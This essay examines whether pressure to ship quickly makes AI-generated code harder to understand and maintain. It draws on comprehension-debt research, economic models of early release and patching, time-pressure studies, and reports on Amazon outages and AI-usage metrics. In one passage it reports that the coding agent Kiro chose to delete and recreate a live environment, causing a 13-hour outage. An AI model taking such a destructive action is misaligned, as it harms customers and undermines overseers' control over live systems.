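# Does market pressure to ship quickly make AI-generated code harder to understand and maintain?

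## The claim and the terms needed to test it

AI coding tools write software from instructions in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which learn patterns from enormous collections of text and code, and they produce working programs far faster than a person can type them. After a program is written, someone has to fix its faults, adapt it to new laws and hardware, and add features that customers request, often for many years. Many programmers worry that companies rushing to release products will use these tools without taking the time to understand the code they produce, and that when a system later needs changing, nobody on the staff will be able to explain it.

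The worry runs together four claims about cause and effect:

1. Competition raises the reward for releasing early.
2. Firms respond by spending less time understanding their software.
3. AI lowers the cost of producing code faster than it lowers the cost of understanding it.
4. The resulting gap makes later changes slower or riskier.

The argument depends on all four. If AI makes code harder to maintain whether or not a firm has rivals, there is still a problem, but market pressure isn't the cause.

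### What would count against each link

The argument that competition makes firms ship sooner starts with customers who reward speed. In *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, Cunningham (1992) reported that his firm's customers, who managed short-term investments, valued its responsiveness at least as much as how well the product met their current needs. This is one developer's account of one market. The general claim would be weaker if firms with many rivals released no earlier than firms with few, or if customers punished faulty early releases so heavily that firms earned more by waiting.

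In MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI* (2025), developers admitted that they "sneak in" repairs to old code during other work because managers rarely approve time for it. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build AI systems for software work, one participant said, "You first let it run, and if it works, you keep moving forward." Both accounts show people putting off work that they know they will need. Neither compares firms under heavy competition with firms under light competition, so they don't establish whether market pressure leads firms to spend less time understanding code.

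Ahmad (2026), in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, studied 621 diaries by students on software projects and found that some accepted AI-generated code without understanding why it worked, because that was quicker. These students had deadlines but no competitors, which complicates the link between market pressure and code that is hard to understand. Competition explains little of the problem if people without competitors skip understanding as often as people with them, or if firms under pressure don't cut the time they spend reading and checking code.

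The claim about relative effort is easier to test by experiment. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one small piece of Java code by hand and another with a chat assistant. The researchers then planted errors in both pieces and timed how long participants took to find them, without having warned them that their understanding would be tested. Participants wrote code significantly faster with the assistant, but they found errors 20% faster, and found 11% more of them, in code they had written themselves. The tasks were tiny, though, and the assistant was a modest model run on the researchers' own hardware with its reasoning mode off, so the 20% figure is a poor guide to large systems or current tools.

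This link would fail if AI reduced the effort of reading code as much as it reduces the effort of writing it. Phoenix (2026), in *Comprehension Debt Is Refinanceable*, proposes aiming for this by making understanding easy to regenerate on demand, arguing that "debt you can refinance at zero percent is not really debt". That is right if regenerating understanding takes almost no effort, but this needs to be shown. Evidence from code review, the check of a proposed change by someone other than its author, suggests that it still takes more effort than that. LeadDev's *AI code is correct and still costs you more* (2026) covers a year-long study of 3.52 million code changes, in which AI-generated changes led to 1.92 times as many blocking review threads, the discussions that hold up a change until someone settles them. However, reviewers may be warier of AI code, which would raise the count even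 if the code were no harder to understand.

Finally, the gap in understanding has to make later changes slower or more prone to faults. Some of Ahmad's students accepted code in one sprint, a short fixed period of work, and got stuck when they had to modify it in a later one. Evidence that newcomers change AI-assisted code as quickly as handwritten code, and with as few new faults, would count against this. The link would also fail if AI systems maintained the code so well that people didn't need to understand it.

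### Maintainability and technical debt

The 2011 edition of ISO 25010, an international standard for software quality, defines maintainability as the "degree of effectiveness and efficiency" with which people can modify a product to improve it, correct it, or adapt it to new surroundings and requirements. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition. Borg works at CodeScene, a company that sells a tool for measuring code quality.

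The ISO 25000 portal's page *Maintainability* lists five parts of the definition. Modularity is how little a change to one component affects the others. Reusability is how far parts of one system can be used in another. Analysability is how easily someone can work out what a change will affect, diagnose a failure, or find the part that needs modifying. Modifiability is how far people can change the product without adding defects or making it worse. Testability is how easily they can set test criteria and check whether the product meets them. Analysability depends most directly on understanding the code, and a program that passes every test can still be hard to analyse.

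ISO/IEC (2023) has since replaced that edition. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25010* page paraphrases maintainability as now concerning modification "by the intended maintainers". Under that definition, code that only an AI system can work with has very poor maintainability if the intended maintainers are people, but may be acceptable if they aren't.

Technical debt now usually means design or coding choices that save time today but make later changes more difficult. Cunningham coined the metaphor to explain why the WyCash team kept reworking code that already ran, and used it in the 1992 report to warn against leaving first versions as they were: "Shipping first time code is like going into debt". A little debt speeds up development if the team soon repays it by rewriting the code. The WyCash team rewrote the mature parts of its program many times, which Cunningham called consolidation and considered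 essential to understanding and extending the program. If a team left the debt unpaid, the interest was the time its programmers spent working around not-quite-right code, and too much immature code would make a program "unmasterable".

Programmers later took the debt metaphor as a licence for sloppy work, a reading Cunningham rejected in a 2009 talk, *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*. In his account, a team borrows when it releases software based on a partial understanding of the problem. It repays by refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does, so that the program reflects what the team has learned since. Debt in this sense builds up when the team learns more about the problem but doesn't update the program to match. The usual complaint about AI-generated code is the opposite, that the program contains things the team hasn't learned.

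In *Technical Debt*, Fowler warns that teams that neglect internal quality to go faster stop gaining speed within weeks, not months. If that is right, a firm that neglects quality to beat a rival may well fail to beat it, and competition ought to discourage such neglect.

### Programs as theories

The computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) argued in *Programming as Theory Building* that the main product of programming is a theory that the programmers hold, and that the program text is secondary. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do something and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program can explain how each part corresponds to something in the world and why it is the way it is. They can also see how best to fit in a new demand, because they recognise how it resembles things the program already does. Naur thought that no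 documentation could fully convey this knowledge.

The main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine. One group built it, and a second group wanted to extend it to handle a slightly larger language. The second group had the full program text, notes on it, and long written discussions of the design, and could ask the first group for advice. Even so, in several major cases it proposed patches that would have wrecked the compiler's simple structure. The first group spotted the problems at once and found easy solutions within the existing design. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but many additions had made it useless.

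In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. The program may keep running and producing useful results, and its death becomes apparent only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Naur considered it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the theory from documents alone, and advised new teams to discard the old program text and solve the problem afresh.

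The evidence doesn't quite support that claim. Naur relied on two cases, from personal experience or first-hand reports, and the compiler's later owners kept modifying it for years, so the story shows only expensive decay. Still, Naur's terms describe the present worry clearly. A program that an AI system writes and nobody studies would be dead on release, unless the AI system can itself hold the theory of the program. Naur tied theories to human beings and would have denied that it could.

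### Code that nobody has read

Long functions, cryptic names and deep nesting make code hard to read, and refactoring helps. But a team also won't understand clear code that it has never read, and refactoring won't fix that because someone has to study the code. Storey (2026) argues in *Cognitive Debt* that code produced by AI agents could be easy to understand and the people involved might still have "lost the plot". Storey calls a team's loss of shared understanding cognitive debt, and discusses it alongside technical debt and intent debt, which is the lack of good records of what a system is for.

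One practitioner in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) complains that teams blame messy code and hurried work when they actually lack knowledge of the system. Another insists that the issue "is not an AI problem" and that AI amplifies a bad practice that already existed. This objection is compatible with the causal claim, which requires only that AI amplify the practice.

Jason Gorman, the founder of Codemanship, used the phrase "comprehension debt" in September 2025. By the end of October, Sanglé-Ferrière (2025), whose company sells AI code review, had credited Gorman in *The real problem with AI coding* with coining it. In posts including Gorman's *Super-Mediocrity*, the phrase means the extra time people need to build up their understanding when the tool can't do what they want. In March 2026, *Comprehension Debt* (Osmani, 2026) defined it as the growing gap between how much code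 a system contains and how much of it any human understands.

Better tools shrink the debt as Gorman defines it, because that debt matters only when the tool gets stuck. Under Osmani's definition, the debt is a gap that grows with every unread line, however capable the tools are. Osmani's definition is more useful for testing the claim because it leaves open whether the gap ever causes problems. The size of the gap is also hard to infer from how much AI a team uses. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) argues that a learner can delegate heavily and still check, explain and maintain the results, while a single opaque but critical component can create a large debt.

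### Three generations of tools

Borg and colleagues, following Kim and Yegge, divide AI coding tools into three generations. Completion tools such as GitHub Copilot, which came out in October 2021, suggest the next piece of code based on the surrounding code. Chat tools, which arrived with ChatGPT in November 2022, write whole functions on request. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex plan a larger task, edit the files, run tests, and revise their work until they meet a stopping condition.

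Each generation of AI coding tools removes an occasion for a person to read the code. Someone using completion accepts or rejects small pieces while writing. Someone using chat still has to fit the answer into the existing program, which one of Ahmad's students wrote was hard to do without understanding the answer. An agent also fits the code into the program. Oertel and colleagues cite a study by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built a website, some with an agent and some with a chatbot. The agent users scored substantially lower on questions about the contents and purpose of their own code.

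A reassuring result for chat tools doesn't establish the same for agents, and a bad result for an early agent may not hold for a later one. Publication dates are a poor guide to which tools a study covers. Borg and colleagues published in 2025 but ran their experiment in late 2024, largely before agents. Oertel and colleagues published in November 2026 but tested a chat assistant.

### What the usual measures capture

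Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün (2026), in *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code*, reviewed 24 studies and found both improvements and risks. The findings probably differ in part because the studies measure quite different things.

Static analysis tools read code without running it and warn of possible defects. Many also flag code smells, which are patterns such as overlong functions that tend to make code harder to change. Warnings are easy to count across thousands of projects, but the total tends to rise with the amount of code, and some warnings are false alarms. These tools also can't detect when nobody remembers why the code was designed the way it was. CodeScene's CodeHealth metric combines more than 25 smells into a score from 1 to 10. Borg and colleagues cite evidence that poor scores are associated with higher maintenance costs and more defects, though that evidence comes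 from their own earlier work.

Complexity scores count the branches and nested conditions a reader must follow, but they ignore names. Gorman gives the example of a line that calculates an average as `sum(ratings)/len(ratings)`. The line is much harder to follow when rewritten as `s(r)/l(r)`, but it has the same number of branches. Gorman's rough test is to ask ten developers to predict what a piece of code will do. If eight are right, the code is 80% comprehensible to that audience. This measures understanding directly, but it takes up ten developers' time.

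Duplication matters because a fix to one copy may be needed in all the others. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports that duplication rose 81% and code reuse fell 70%. However, copies can be readable, and many may never need a fix.

The time a developer needs to make a change is the measure closest to the ISO definition, which is why Borg and colleagues use it. It also depends on the developer's skill, so a fair comparison requires many people and random assignment. In their study, developers new to the code make the changes, so the result shows how well newcomers can work with the code but not whether the original authors understood what they handed over. Oertel and colleagues did test authors on their own code, by having them look for errors, but only shortly after they wrote it.

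Companies' own dashboards are even worse for this purpose. Osmani points out that delivery speed and test coverage can look excellent while understanding of the code declines, because neither measures it.

The traditional measures may also lose their meaning. ploeh (2026) argues in *Does code quality still matter?* that rules such as avoiding long methods and using descriptive names grew out of the limits of human cognition, and are unlikely to carry over to code that language models maintain. Gorman disagrees, at least for now. In SE Radio's *Jason Gorman on the Effective Use of AI for Software Development* (2026), he makes a case for writing readable code even when AI generates it. If ploeh is right, a rise in code smells could hurt human maintainers but make little difference to agents.

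## When releasing early and repairing later pays: two economic models

Releasing unfinished software can be a reasonable choice for a firm, because customers get to use the product sooner and the firm can repair it afterwards. Economists and software researchers have modelled when this is worthwhile, and their models help show which costs AI would have to change to make early release a bad choice.

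### Why a large market favours an early, buggy release

Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006), in *Sell First, Fix Later*, modelled a software firm that chooses when to release a product and how much to invest in fixing it later. Releasing sooner means releasing with more bugs. The model relies on the cost of repair being fixed, since once a firm has written a patch, sending it to one more customer costs almost nothing. A hypothetical patch that costs $100,000 to write works out at $100 per customer for a firm with a thousand customers and ten cents for a firm with a million. A carmaker with a faulty brake has to pay for parts and labour on every car, so selling more cars doesn't spread the cost in the same way.

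A software firm with a larger market therefore has more reason to release a buggy product early and patch it later. In the model's version for physical goods, market size has no such effect on quality. With comparable costs, a software monopolist releases a buggier product than a monopolist selling physical goods, but invests more in support afterwards. In a working-paper version of the model, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) showed that early release and patching reinforce each other, because a firm that invests more in its ability to patch can enter the market sooner.

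The software monopolist in the model releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society as a whole. This is probably because a monopolist's price keeps some customers away, leaving fewer copies over which to spread the cost of patches. Customers as a group would be better off getting a buggier product sooner.

The 2003 version also covers a market with two firms. The firm whose product customers value more always enters earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but customers still get more value from it because they can start using it sooner and the firm spends more on patches.

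The model supports the idea that competition makes firms ship earlier, but only in theory and only for the stronger of two firms. Rivals also split the customers, and a firm with fewer customers has less reason to release early, so more competitors might not make every firm ship sooner. The model also suggests that shipping early isn't necessarily bad for users.

*Patching the Cloud* (2015) compares a vendor that runs its software as an online service with one whose customers run the software themselves. Even though the online vendor bears more of the cost of its bugs, because it runs the software, in the model it does best by releasing earlier and with more defects than the other vendor, and by patching a smaller proportion of those defects. It also makes a larger profit.

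In all of these models, a firm can pay for a patch to fix a bug. Part of that money covers the time someone spends working out why the program failed, so patches are more expensive when nobody has read the code. A firm with millions of customers could pay engineers to study such code for a month and still profit, whereas a firm with fifty customers might not. If the fixed-cost argument is right, firms with popular products can carry more comprehension debt than firms with niche ones, whether or not they have rivals.

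### Competition and the speed of repair

Releasing early and repairing later is good for customers only if firms make the repairs. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, tested whether competition encourages this by comparing security flaws that affected different numbers of vendors. They found that vendors patched a flaw faster when it also affected direct rivals, and when it affected firms in other markets.

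*Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005), an earlier workshop version, estimated the size of these effects. Competition brought a patch forward by 52 days on average, because users could compare vendors and punish the slow ones. The risk that another vendor's patch would reveal the flaw brought it forward by about 24 days. Vendors with 10% higher sales of a product patched it about 2.5 days sooner, as the fixed-cost argument implies.

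Competition seems to affect web browsers differently. Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, studied 586 browser flaws patched between 2007 and 2016 and found that vendors released patches about five days sooner when they had one fewer competitor. Jo argues that because browsers are free, vendors compete for users on quality, and each extra rival reduces what a vendor can gain by investing in it. In Jo's model, a monopolist invests nothing in security, firms invest the most when there are two of them, and each invests less as more join. The data also suggest that a vendor with a very large market share patches more slowly.

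*The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024) found the same pattern in data from 2009 to 2018. Internet Explorer accounted for 441 of the 586 flaws, so the result depends heavily on one company, although Jo's analysis allowed for differences between vendors and for change over time.

The effect of competition on repair therefore seems to depend on the market. Where competition speeds up patches, it rewards firms for employing people who can find faults quickly, which gives firms a reason to understand their code. But customers can see a slow security patch much more easily than a program becoming harder to change, so competition probably protects that understanding only where customers would notice if it were missing.

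### When a shortcut pays

A startup often doesn't know whether anyone wants its product. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari (2026), in *Strategic Technical Debt*, ask when such a firm should build a quick, poor version to find out. Their paper is a theory draft, dated August 2026, with no empirical results. Its basic model uses these quantities:

- **p** is the probability that the idea turns out to be right.
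- **δ** is a discount factor, at most 1, that converts later costs and benefits into today's terms.
- **C_r** is the cost of building a robust version now, and **C_s** is the lower cost of the shortcut version.
- **D** is the cost of later bringing the shortcut version up to standard, which the firm pays only if the idea succeeds.
- **V** is what the product is worth if the idea succeeds. The model assumes that V is larger than D.
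- **Π_r** and **Π_s** are the values of whatever the firm can reuse from the robust and shortcut versions if the idea fails. **ΔΠ** is the difference, Π_r − Π_s.

The robust version is worth

W_r = −C_r + δ[pV + (1 − p)Π_r]

and the shortcut version is worth

W_s = −C_s + δ[p(V − D) + (1 − p)Π_s].

Subtracting one from the other removes V, because the firm gets the same product in the end if the idea succeeds. A firm that cares only about the average outcome should take the shortcut when

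C_r − C_s > δ[pD + (1 − p)ΔΠ].

The left side is what the shortcut saves today, and the right side is its expected cost later. That cost comes from repairs if the idea succeeds and from less reusable code if it fails.

Startups are often told to cut the most corners when they are least sure of their idea. The rule supports this if failure would end the project, because the firm would then neither pay D nor reuse any of the code. If the firm would try something similar after a failure, robust parts would keep their value, and when ΔΠ is large enough, the robust version is better even for an idea that is unlikely to succeed.

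Because V drops out, a more valuable market doesn't make the shortcut any more attractive under this rule. But the model has no competitors, and Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari acknowledge that rivals could justify more debt than the rule allows. If shipping first raised the chance of success, V would no longer cancel, and a valuable enough market could justify almost any shortcut.

The table applies the rule to illustrative figures, with p = 0.3 and δ = 0.9.

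| | Before AI | AI makes only building cheaper | AI makes building and repair cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust version, C_r | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Shortcut version, C_s | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Later repair, D | 120 | 120 | 30 |
| Lost reusable value, ΔΠ | 20 | 20 | 6 |
| Saving today, C_r − C_s | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Expected later cost | 45 | 45 | 11.9 |
| Does the shortcut pay? | Yes | No | Yes |

Before AI, the expected later cost of the shortcut is 0.9 × (0.3 × 120 + 0.7 × 20) = 45, which is less than the 60 the firm saves. If AI makes only building cheaper, careful work costs less, so the shortcut saves just 20 and is no longer worthwhile. Contrary to the usual worry, cheaper code generation alone is therefore a reason to take *fewer* shortcuts.

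If AI also makes repair cheap enough, the shortcut pays again. ΔΠ falls along with D because reusable parts are worth less when new ones are cheap to make. Repair costs don't have to fall quite as far as building costs. In this example, the saving from the shortcut fell by two-thirds, but the shortcut pays again once D and ΔΠ fall by more than about 56%.

A firm has no obvious reason to pay 120 to repair a program it could rebuild properly for 30, as the middle case assumes. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari also argue that, before launch, repair should never cost more than a rebuild. With D capped at 30 and ΔΠ still at 20, the expected later cost drops to 20.7, almost exactly what the shortcut saves.

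The cap can fail once the product has users, because a new version must carry over their data and reproduce behaviour that they rely on but nobody wrote down. Naur's advice to throw away a dead program and solve the problem afresh is easiest to follow before anyone depends on the program. After that, a lack of understanding can keep D high even when code costs very little to write. Agents that could reliably repair such programs would lower D even if nobody on the staff understood the code.

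### Debt that costs something while the firm holds it

The firm in this model pays D only if it succeeds. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari call such debt strategic, and distinguish it from toxic debt, which keeps costing the firm money until it is repaired. To tell the two apart, they ask whether the firm would have borne any of the cost if it closed tomorrow. A prototype that can serve only one customer is strategic debt, because the firm will need to change it only if more customers come. An unpatched security hole is toxic, since attackers can exploit it while the firm is still finding out whether anyone wants the product.

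Some debt starts out harmless and gets worse. The draft calls a shortcut contagious when other parts of the program come to depend on it, because each new dependent part raises the eventual cost of repair. The draft recommends repeating the test when something outside the shortcut first depends on it, or when the shortcut has survived a set number of releases.

Comprehension debt can be either strategic or toxic. If a firm generates a prototype in a weekend, shows it to ten people and deletes it, the debt is strategic because nobody ever needs to understand the code. The debt becomes toxic if the firm keeps the prototype running and adds to it every week. Staff who don't understand the code then lose time whenever they investigate a fault or try to fit in a new feature, even if the product eventually fails. The debt also tends to grow, because these staff will struggle to judge what they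 add to the code. Comprehension debt is therefore mostly toxic in software that is in use and still changing.

Costs that fall on the firm whether or not it succeeds can reverse the answer in the worked example, and the basic rule omits them. When AI makes both building and repair cheaper, the shortcut is ahead by only about 8. If slower work and extra faults cost more than that in present value, the robust version is better. This assumes the staff would understand the robust version, which they may not if an AI system wrote it too.

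The test is also hard to apply to code nobody has read, because someone has to know that a program stores passwords insecurely before they can classify that flaw as toxic. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari predict that as AI makes building cheaper, firms will find it easier to work out whether a shortcut saves money, and knowing what kind of debt they have taken on will become the main difficulty. They haven't tested this prediction.

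### Deadlines and hidden shortcuts

The models so far treat a firm as one decision-maker that knows which shortcuts it has taken. In a real company, developers can take shortcuts that their managers never see. INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001) describes a team that was late with software for a new factory. The developers chose a shortcut that they knew would eventually crash the system, by which time their part in it would be less obvious. They met the deadline, but the software failed a few months later, and the shutdown cost more than a delay would have.

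*The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (Austin, 2001) models developers who care about quality but fear for their careers if they miss deadlines. Managers usually add slack to the schedule to protect quality. Austin showed that this doesn't always work, and that managers can sometimes eliminate shortcuts by setting tighter deadlines.

*Impact of time pressure on software quality* (Basten, Müller and colleagues, 2021) presents its model as a game between two developers. Each has the same chance, q, of getting an impossible deadline, and neither knows whether the other has one. A developer with an impossible deadline can admit to being late or take a hidden shortcut. Admitting lateness carries a career penalty, C, but only if the other developer appears to be on time. A single shortcut carries a smaller penalty, Q₁, for both developers, because poor software damages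 the company's reputation.

Suppose your colleague would be honest about an impossible deadline. If you are honest too, you look bad only when your colleague's deadline was realistic, which happens with probability 1 − q. Your expected penalty is therefore (1 − q)C, compared with Q₁ for taking the shortcut. The penalty shrinks as q rises because being late carries less stigma when more people are late. Honesty is at least as good as the shortcut once q reaches 1 − Q₁/C.

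Basten and colleagues tested this with students in Germany. They chose penalties that put the threshold for q at 0.5, so the model predicted that everyone would take shortcuts when q was below 0.5 and nobody would otherwise. In an experiment where 48 students made abstract choices, those facing an impossible deadline chose high quality 25% of the time when q was 0.4, a little under 60% when it was 0.6 or 0.75, and 79% when it was 0.9. Their choices moved in the predicted direction, but without the all-or-nothing switch at 0.5.

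The effect was weaker when another 124 students did small web-programming tasks. The share of honest choices rose from 43% when q was 0.4 to 60% when it was 0.9, but the trend wasn't statistically significant when the researchers compared pairs of students instead of individual decisions. Tighter deadlines also create more occasions for shortcuts. Students took 92 shortcuts when q was 0.4 and 127 when it was 0.9, out of 352 rounds each. A manager who followed the advice in that setting would have got more shortcuts in total, even though developers turned down a larger share of the chances to take one.

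Accepting AI-generated code without studying it fits Austin's description of a shortcut well, because it saves time and a manager can't easily detect it, especially if the code passes its tests. But the factory developers knew what they had done and roughly what would go wrong, while a developer who hasn't read the code knows neither.

### What time pressure did before AI

*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers, nearly all from before AI could write useful code. Among those that measured results in companies or experiments, seven found that time pressure made development more efficient, two found that it helped up to a point, and two found that it made development less efficient. On quality, nine found a decline and three found an improvement, but two of those three improvements were not statistically significant.

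So people under pressure seem to work faster and do somewhat worse work. But the company studies often measured quality by defects or customer satisfaction, and neither is a good measure of how easy a program is to change.

Other findings concern practices that spread understanding of a system through a team. In one survey in the review, lack of time or budget was the most common reason developers gave for not recording why they made their design choices. In another, 75% of 226 respondents named time pressure as an obstacle to code review. A study of 31 developers at four companies found that they avoided programming in pairs when a release was near. Firms were cutting back on these practices under pressure long before they had AI to write the code.

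The review gives much less support to the claim that competition causes the pressure. Kuutila and colleagues conclude that time pressure usually comes from underestimating or otherwise misjudging how much work a project will take, and they describe company cultures that reward long hours. The case closest to market pressure is an internet startup that Perlow and colleagues followed for 19 months and that eventually went bankrupt. Its managers came to believe that they had to make decisions ever faster to survive, and the people making those decisions began to ignore valid objections. But the managers had deliberately created some of the urgency.

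### Understanding as a separate stock

None of these models treats understanding of the code as something a firm can gain or lose independently of the code's quality. *Sell First, Fix Later* includes a cost of patching, and the debt rule includes a cost of repair, but neither cost depends on how many people still know how the program works. The debt draft also assumes that earlier shortcuts don't make later building more expensive, which it lists as a limitation. In Austin's model, developers always know which shortcuts they took.

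In a model with such a stock, understanding would grow when people study or modify the code, and shrink when they leave or when the program grows faster than they can read it. The model could then represent a firm that tells an agent to refactor a messy program. The refactoring might reduce technical debt by making the code much cleaner, but the few people who understood the old version would no longer recognise the code.

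It would also have to allow for firms that don't know their own repair costs. In the worked example where AI makes both building and repair cheaper, the firm expects D to be 30, and the shortcut remains worthwhile until D reaches about 60. A firm whose staff have read the code may be able to tell which figure is closer to its actual D, but one that skipped the reading to save time has to guess, and may not find out until it tries to make the repair.

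## Pressure inside companies: Amazon's outages and the survey evidence

In early March 2026, Amazon's website and shopping app stopped working for nearly six hours. Customers couldn't pay, see prices or open their account details. Amazon blamed an erroneous "software code deployment". Four serious incidents hit the retail site in one week, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*.

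Engineers from the retail division discussed the failures at their weekly operations meeting on 10 March. Attendance is normally optional, but Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, asked staff to come. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* (2026) quotes a briefing note in which Amazon described a "trend of incidents" over recent months. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, along with new uses of generative AI for which the company hadn't yet fully established safeguards. Treadwell wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Roytburg adds that one internal document originally traced the pattern to the third quarter of 2025, and that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

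Amazon disputed much of this in a statement the next day. It said only one of the incidents involved AI tools, none involved AI-written code, and it had introduced no new approval rules. In the incident involving AI tools, an engineer followed wrong advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still called the cause "unrelated to AI" and said the real failure was that its systems let one team's error spread too far.

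Both accounts could be largely true, because Amazon's denial covers a few outages in one week and the briefing note describes a trend over months. The disagreement over senior sign-off is harder to explain. Perhaps Treadwell proposed a rule that Amazon never adopted.

If Amazon is right about that week, the outages aren't evidence that AI-generated code is hard to maintain, but they may still be evidence about how well engineers understand their systems. An engineer who knew the system well might have noticed that the advice was out of date, and a current wiki might have prevented the mistake altogether. The wiki is a small example of what Storey calls intent debt, which AI tools can make more dangerous by presenting outdated documentation as confident advice.

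In an earlier incident, in December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, let its coding agent Kiro change a tool that customers use to track their costs. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", the Financial Times reported, and the tool was down for 13 hours. Amazon blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, in a February post quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*. A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work without intervention and that the result was foreseeable. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems, according to The Stack. This requirement addresses what an agent is allowed to change, which is a separate problem from whether people can understand its code.

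### Speed, layoffs and the outages

None of these reports ties the outages to a target for shipping speed. Bansal's (2026) Guardian article, *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything*, comes closest. It draws on interviews with more than half a dozen current and former Amazon corporate employees. A developer whom Bansal calls Dina said managers had told staff that "speed is the number one priority". Another, called Sarah, predicted that pushing people to use AI for everything would cause more errors like those behind the outages. Neither claimed to know what had caused a particular failure.

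Denny, a software engineer, described a colleague who said an AI agent had saved about a week of work on a feature. When Denny looked at the code review, it contained dozens of comments about basic problems. Denny thought the pressure to use AI had produced worse code and more work for everyone. The reviewers found these problems, so the result was extra review work rather than an outage. Amazon told Bansal that it doesn't require teams to use AI tools and that the vast majority of teams report getting a lot of value from them. Half a dozen anonymous critics are too few to show how common Denny's experience is among roughly 350,000 corporate staff.

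At a company meeting in spring 2025, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned that the company's competitors included startups "working seven days a week, 15 hours a day", according to a Business Insider report that Bansal cites. This is the clearest evidence from Amazon that managers invoke rivals when they ask staff to do more. It is less clear that rivals are the reason they ask. Managers can create urgency that the market doesn't require, as they did in the bankrupt startup that Perlow and colleagues followed.

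Layoffs are another possible explanation for the outages. Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs in the four months before March 2026. Several engineers told the Financial Times that their units were handling more urgent incidents each day because of the job cuts, which Amazon disputes. In Naur's view of programs as theories, a firm that dismisses the people who understand a system loses part of that understanding, even if every line of code is handwritten. More outages after large layoffs would therefore not be surprising, even without AI.

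Lukasz Olejnik, a cybersecurity consultant, thinks companies will adopt AI regardless and objects to "speed for its own sake". In Rogelberg (2026), *'Proceed with caution'*, Olejnik argues that AI tools can produce code faster than a company's checking and release procedures can handle. Haste could plausibly cause outages this way, but Olejnik was commenting from outside Amazon and offered no evidence that it had happened there.

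### When companies count AI use

Many large companies have pressed their engineers to use AI, and some have measured how much they use it, usually in tokens. A token is a chunk of text, about four characters long, that a model reads or writes.

An engineering manager at Meta told Orosz (2026), in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*, that managers considered each engineer's token use when they compared staff for performance ratings. Low use didn't count against an engineer by itself, but managers saw someone who seemed to achieve little and also used few tokens as a clear low performer. Heavy use counted in favour of someone with excellent results. This is one manager's account, though it fits the company's culture. A Meta employee built a leaderboard, "Claudeonomics", that ranked about 85,000 workers by token use. It gave the top users titles such as "Token Legend" (Fortune, 2026) and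 went offline two days after news of it broke.

Uber's developer platform team found that "power users", defined as engineers who used AI agents on at least 20 days a month, produced 52% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for approval). Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, saw this as an unprecedented change in productivity. Orosz objects that the figure doesn't measure the quality of the changes. It also doesn't show that AI caused the difference, since engineers who were already prolific may have been the keenest to adopt agents.

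An engineer told Bansal that some Amazon managers wanted at least 80% of their team to use AI tools every week, and another employee said that promotion forms now included a question about how the candidate had used AI. Amazon replied that it doesn't instruct managers to consider AI use when they evaluate staff. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Amazon had told employees the same about considering token counts in evaluations, but that several employees worried managers were watching the counts anyway. Some staff ran agents on meaningless tasks to climb an unofficial leaderboard called Kirorank, which Amazon then closed.

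Staff at these companies felt pressure to use AI, which is different from pressure to ship quickly. An engineer who gives an agent a pointless task to raise a token count doesn't ship anything sooner. A company could require everyone to use AI and still give them plenty of time to study the results. Managers combine the two pressures when they treat AI use as proof of speed and set schedules accordingly. Denny said managers' biggest question about any task was whether AI could get it done faster.

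Engineers under this kind of pressure can also shift work onto their colleagues. Shopify's chief executive, Toby Lütke, had told staff that using AI was a baseline expectation, but in September 2026 he complained about "slop grenades", which *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes as AI-generated emails and code that leave colleagues with extra work to review. A company that counts tokens or pull requests gives the sender credit without measuring the time colleagues lose.

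By June 2026, Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' AI use as the bills grew, according to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026). In September, Gizmodo covered reports that Meta would stop using token counts and adoption dashboards in evaluations. A Meta spokesperson told WIRED that the company had always judged employees on their contributions. Employees still face pressure to be fast under the new guidance, which tells managers to consider speed along with the quality of the work and the difficulty of the problem, according to 龙 in *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. By then, AI agents were assisting with 93% of Meta's code changes.

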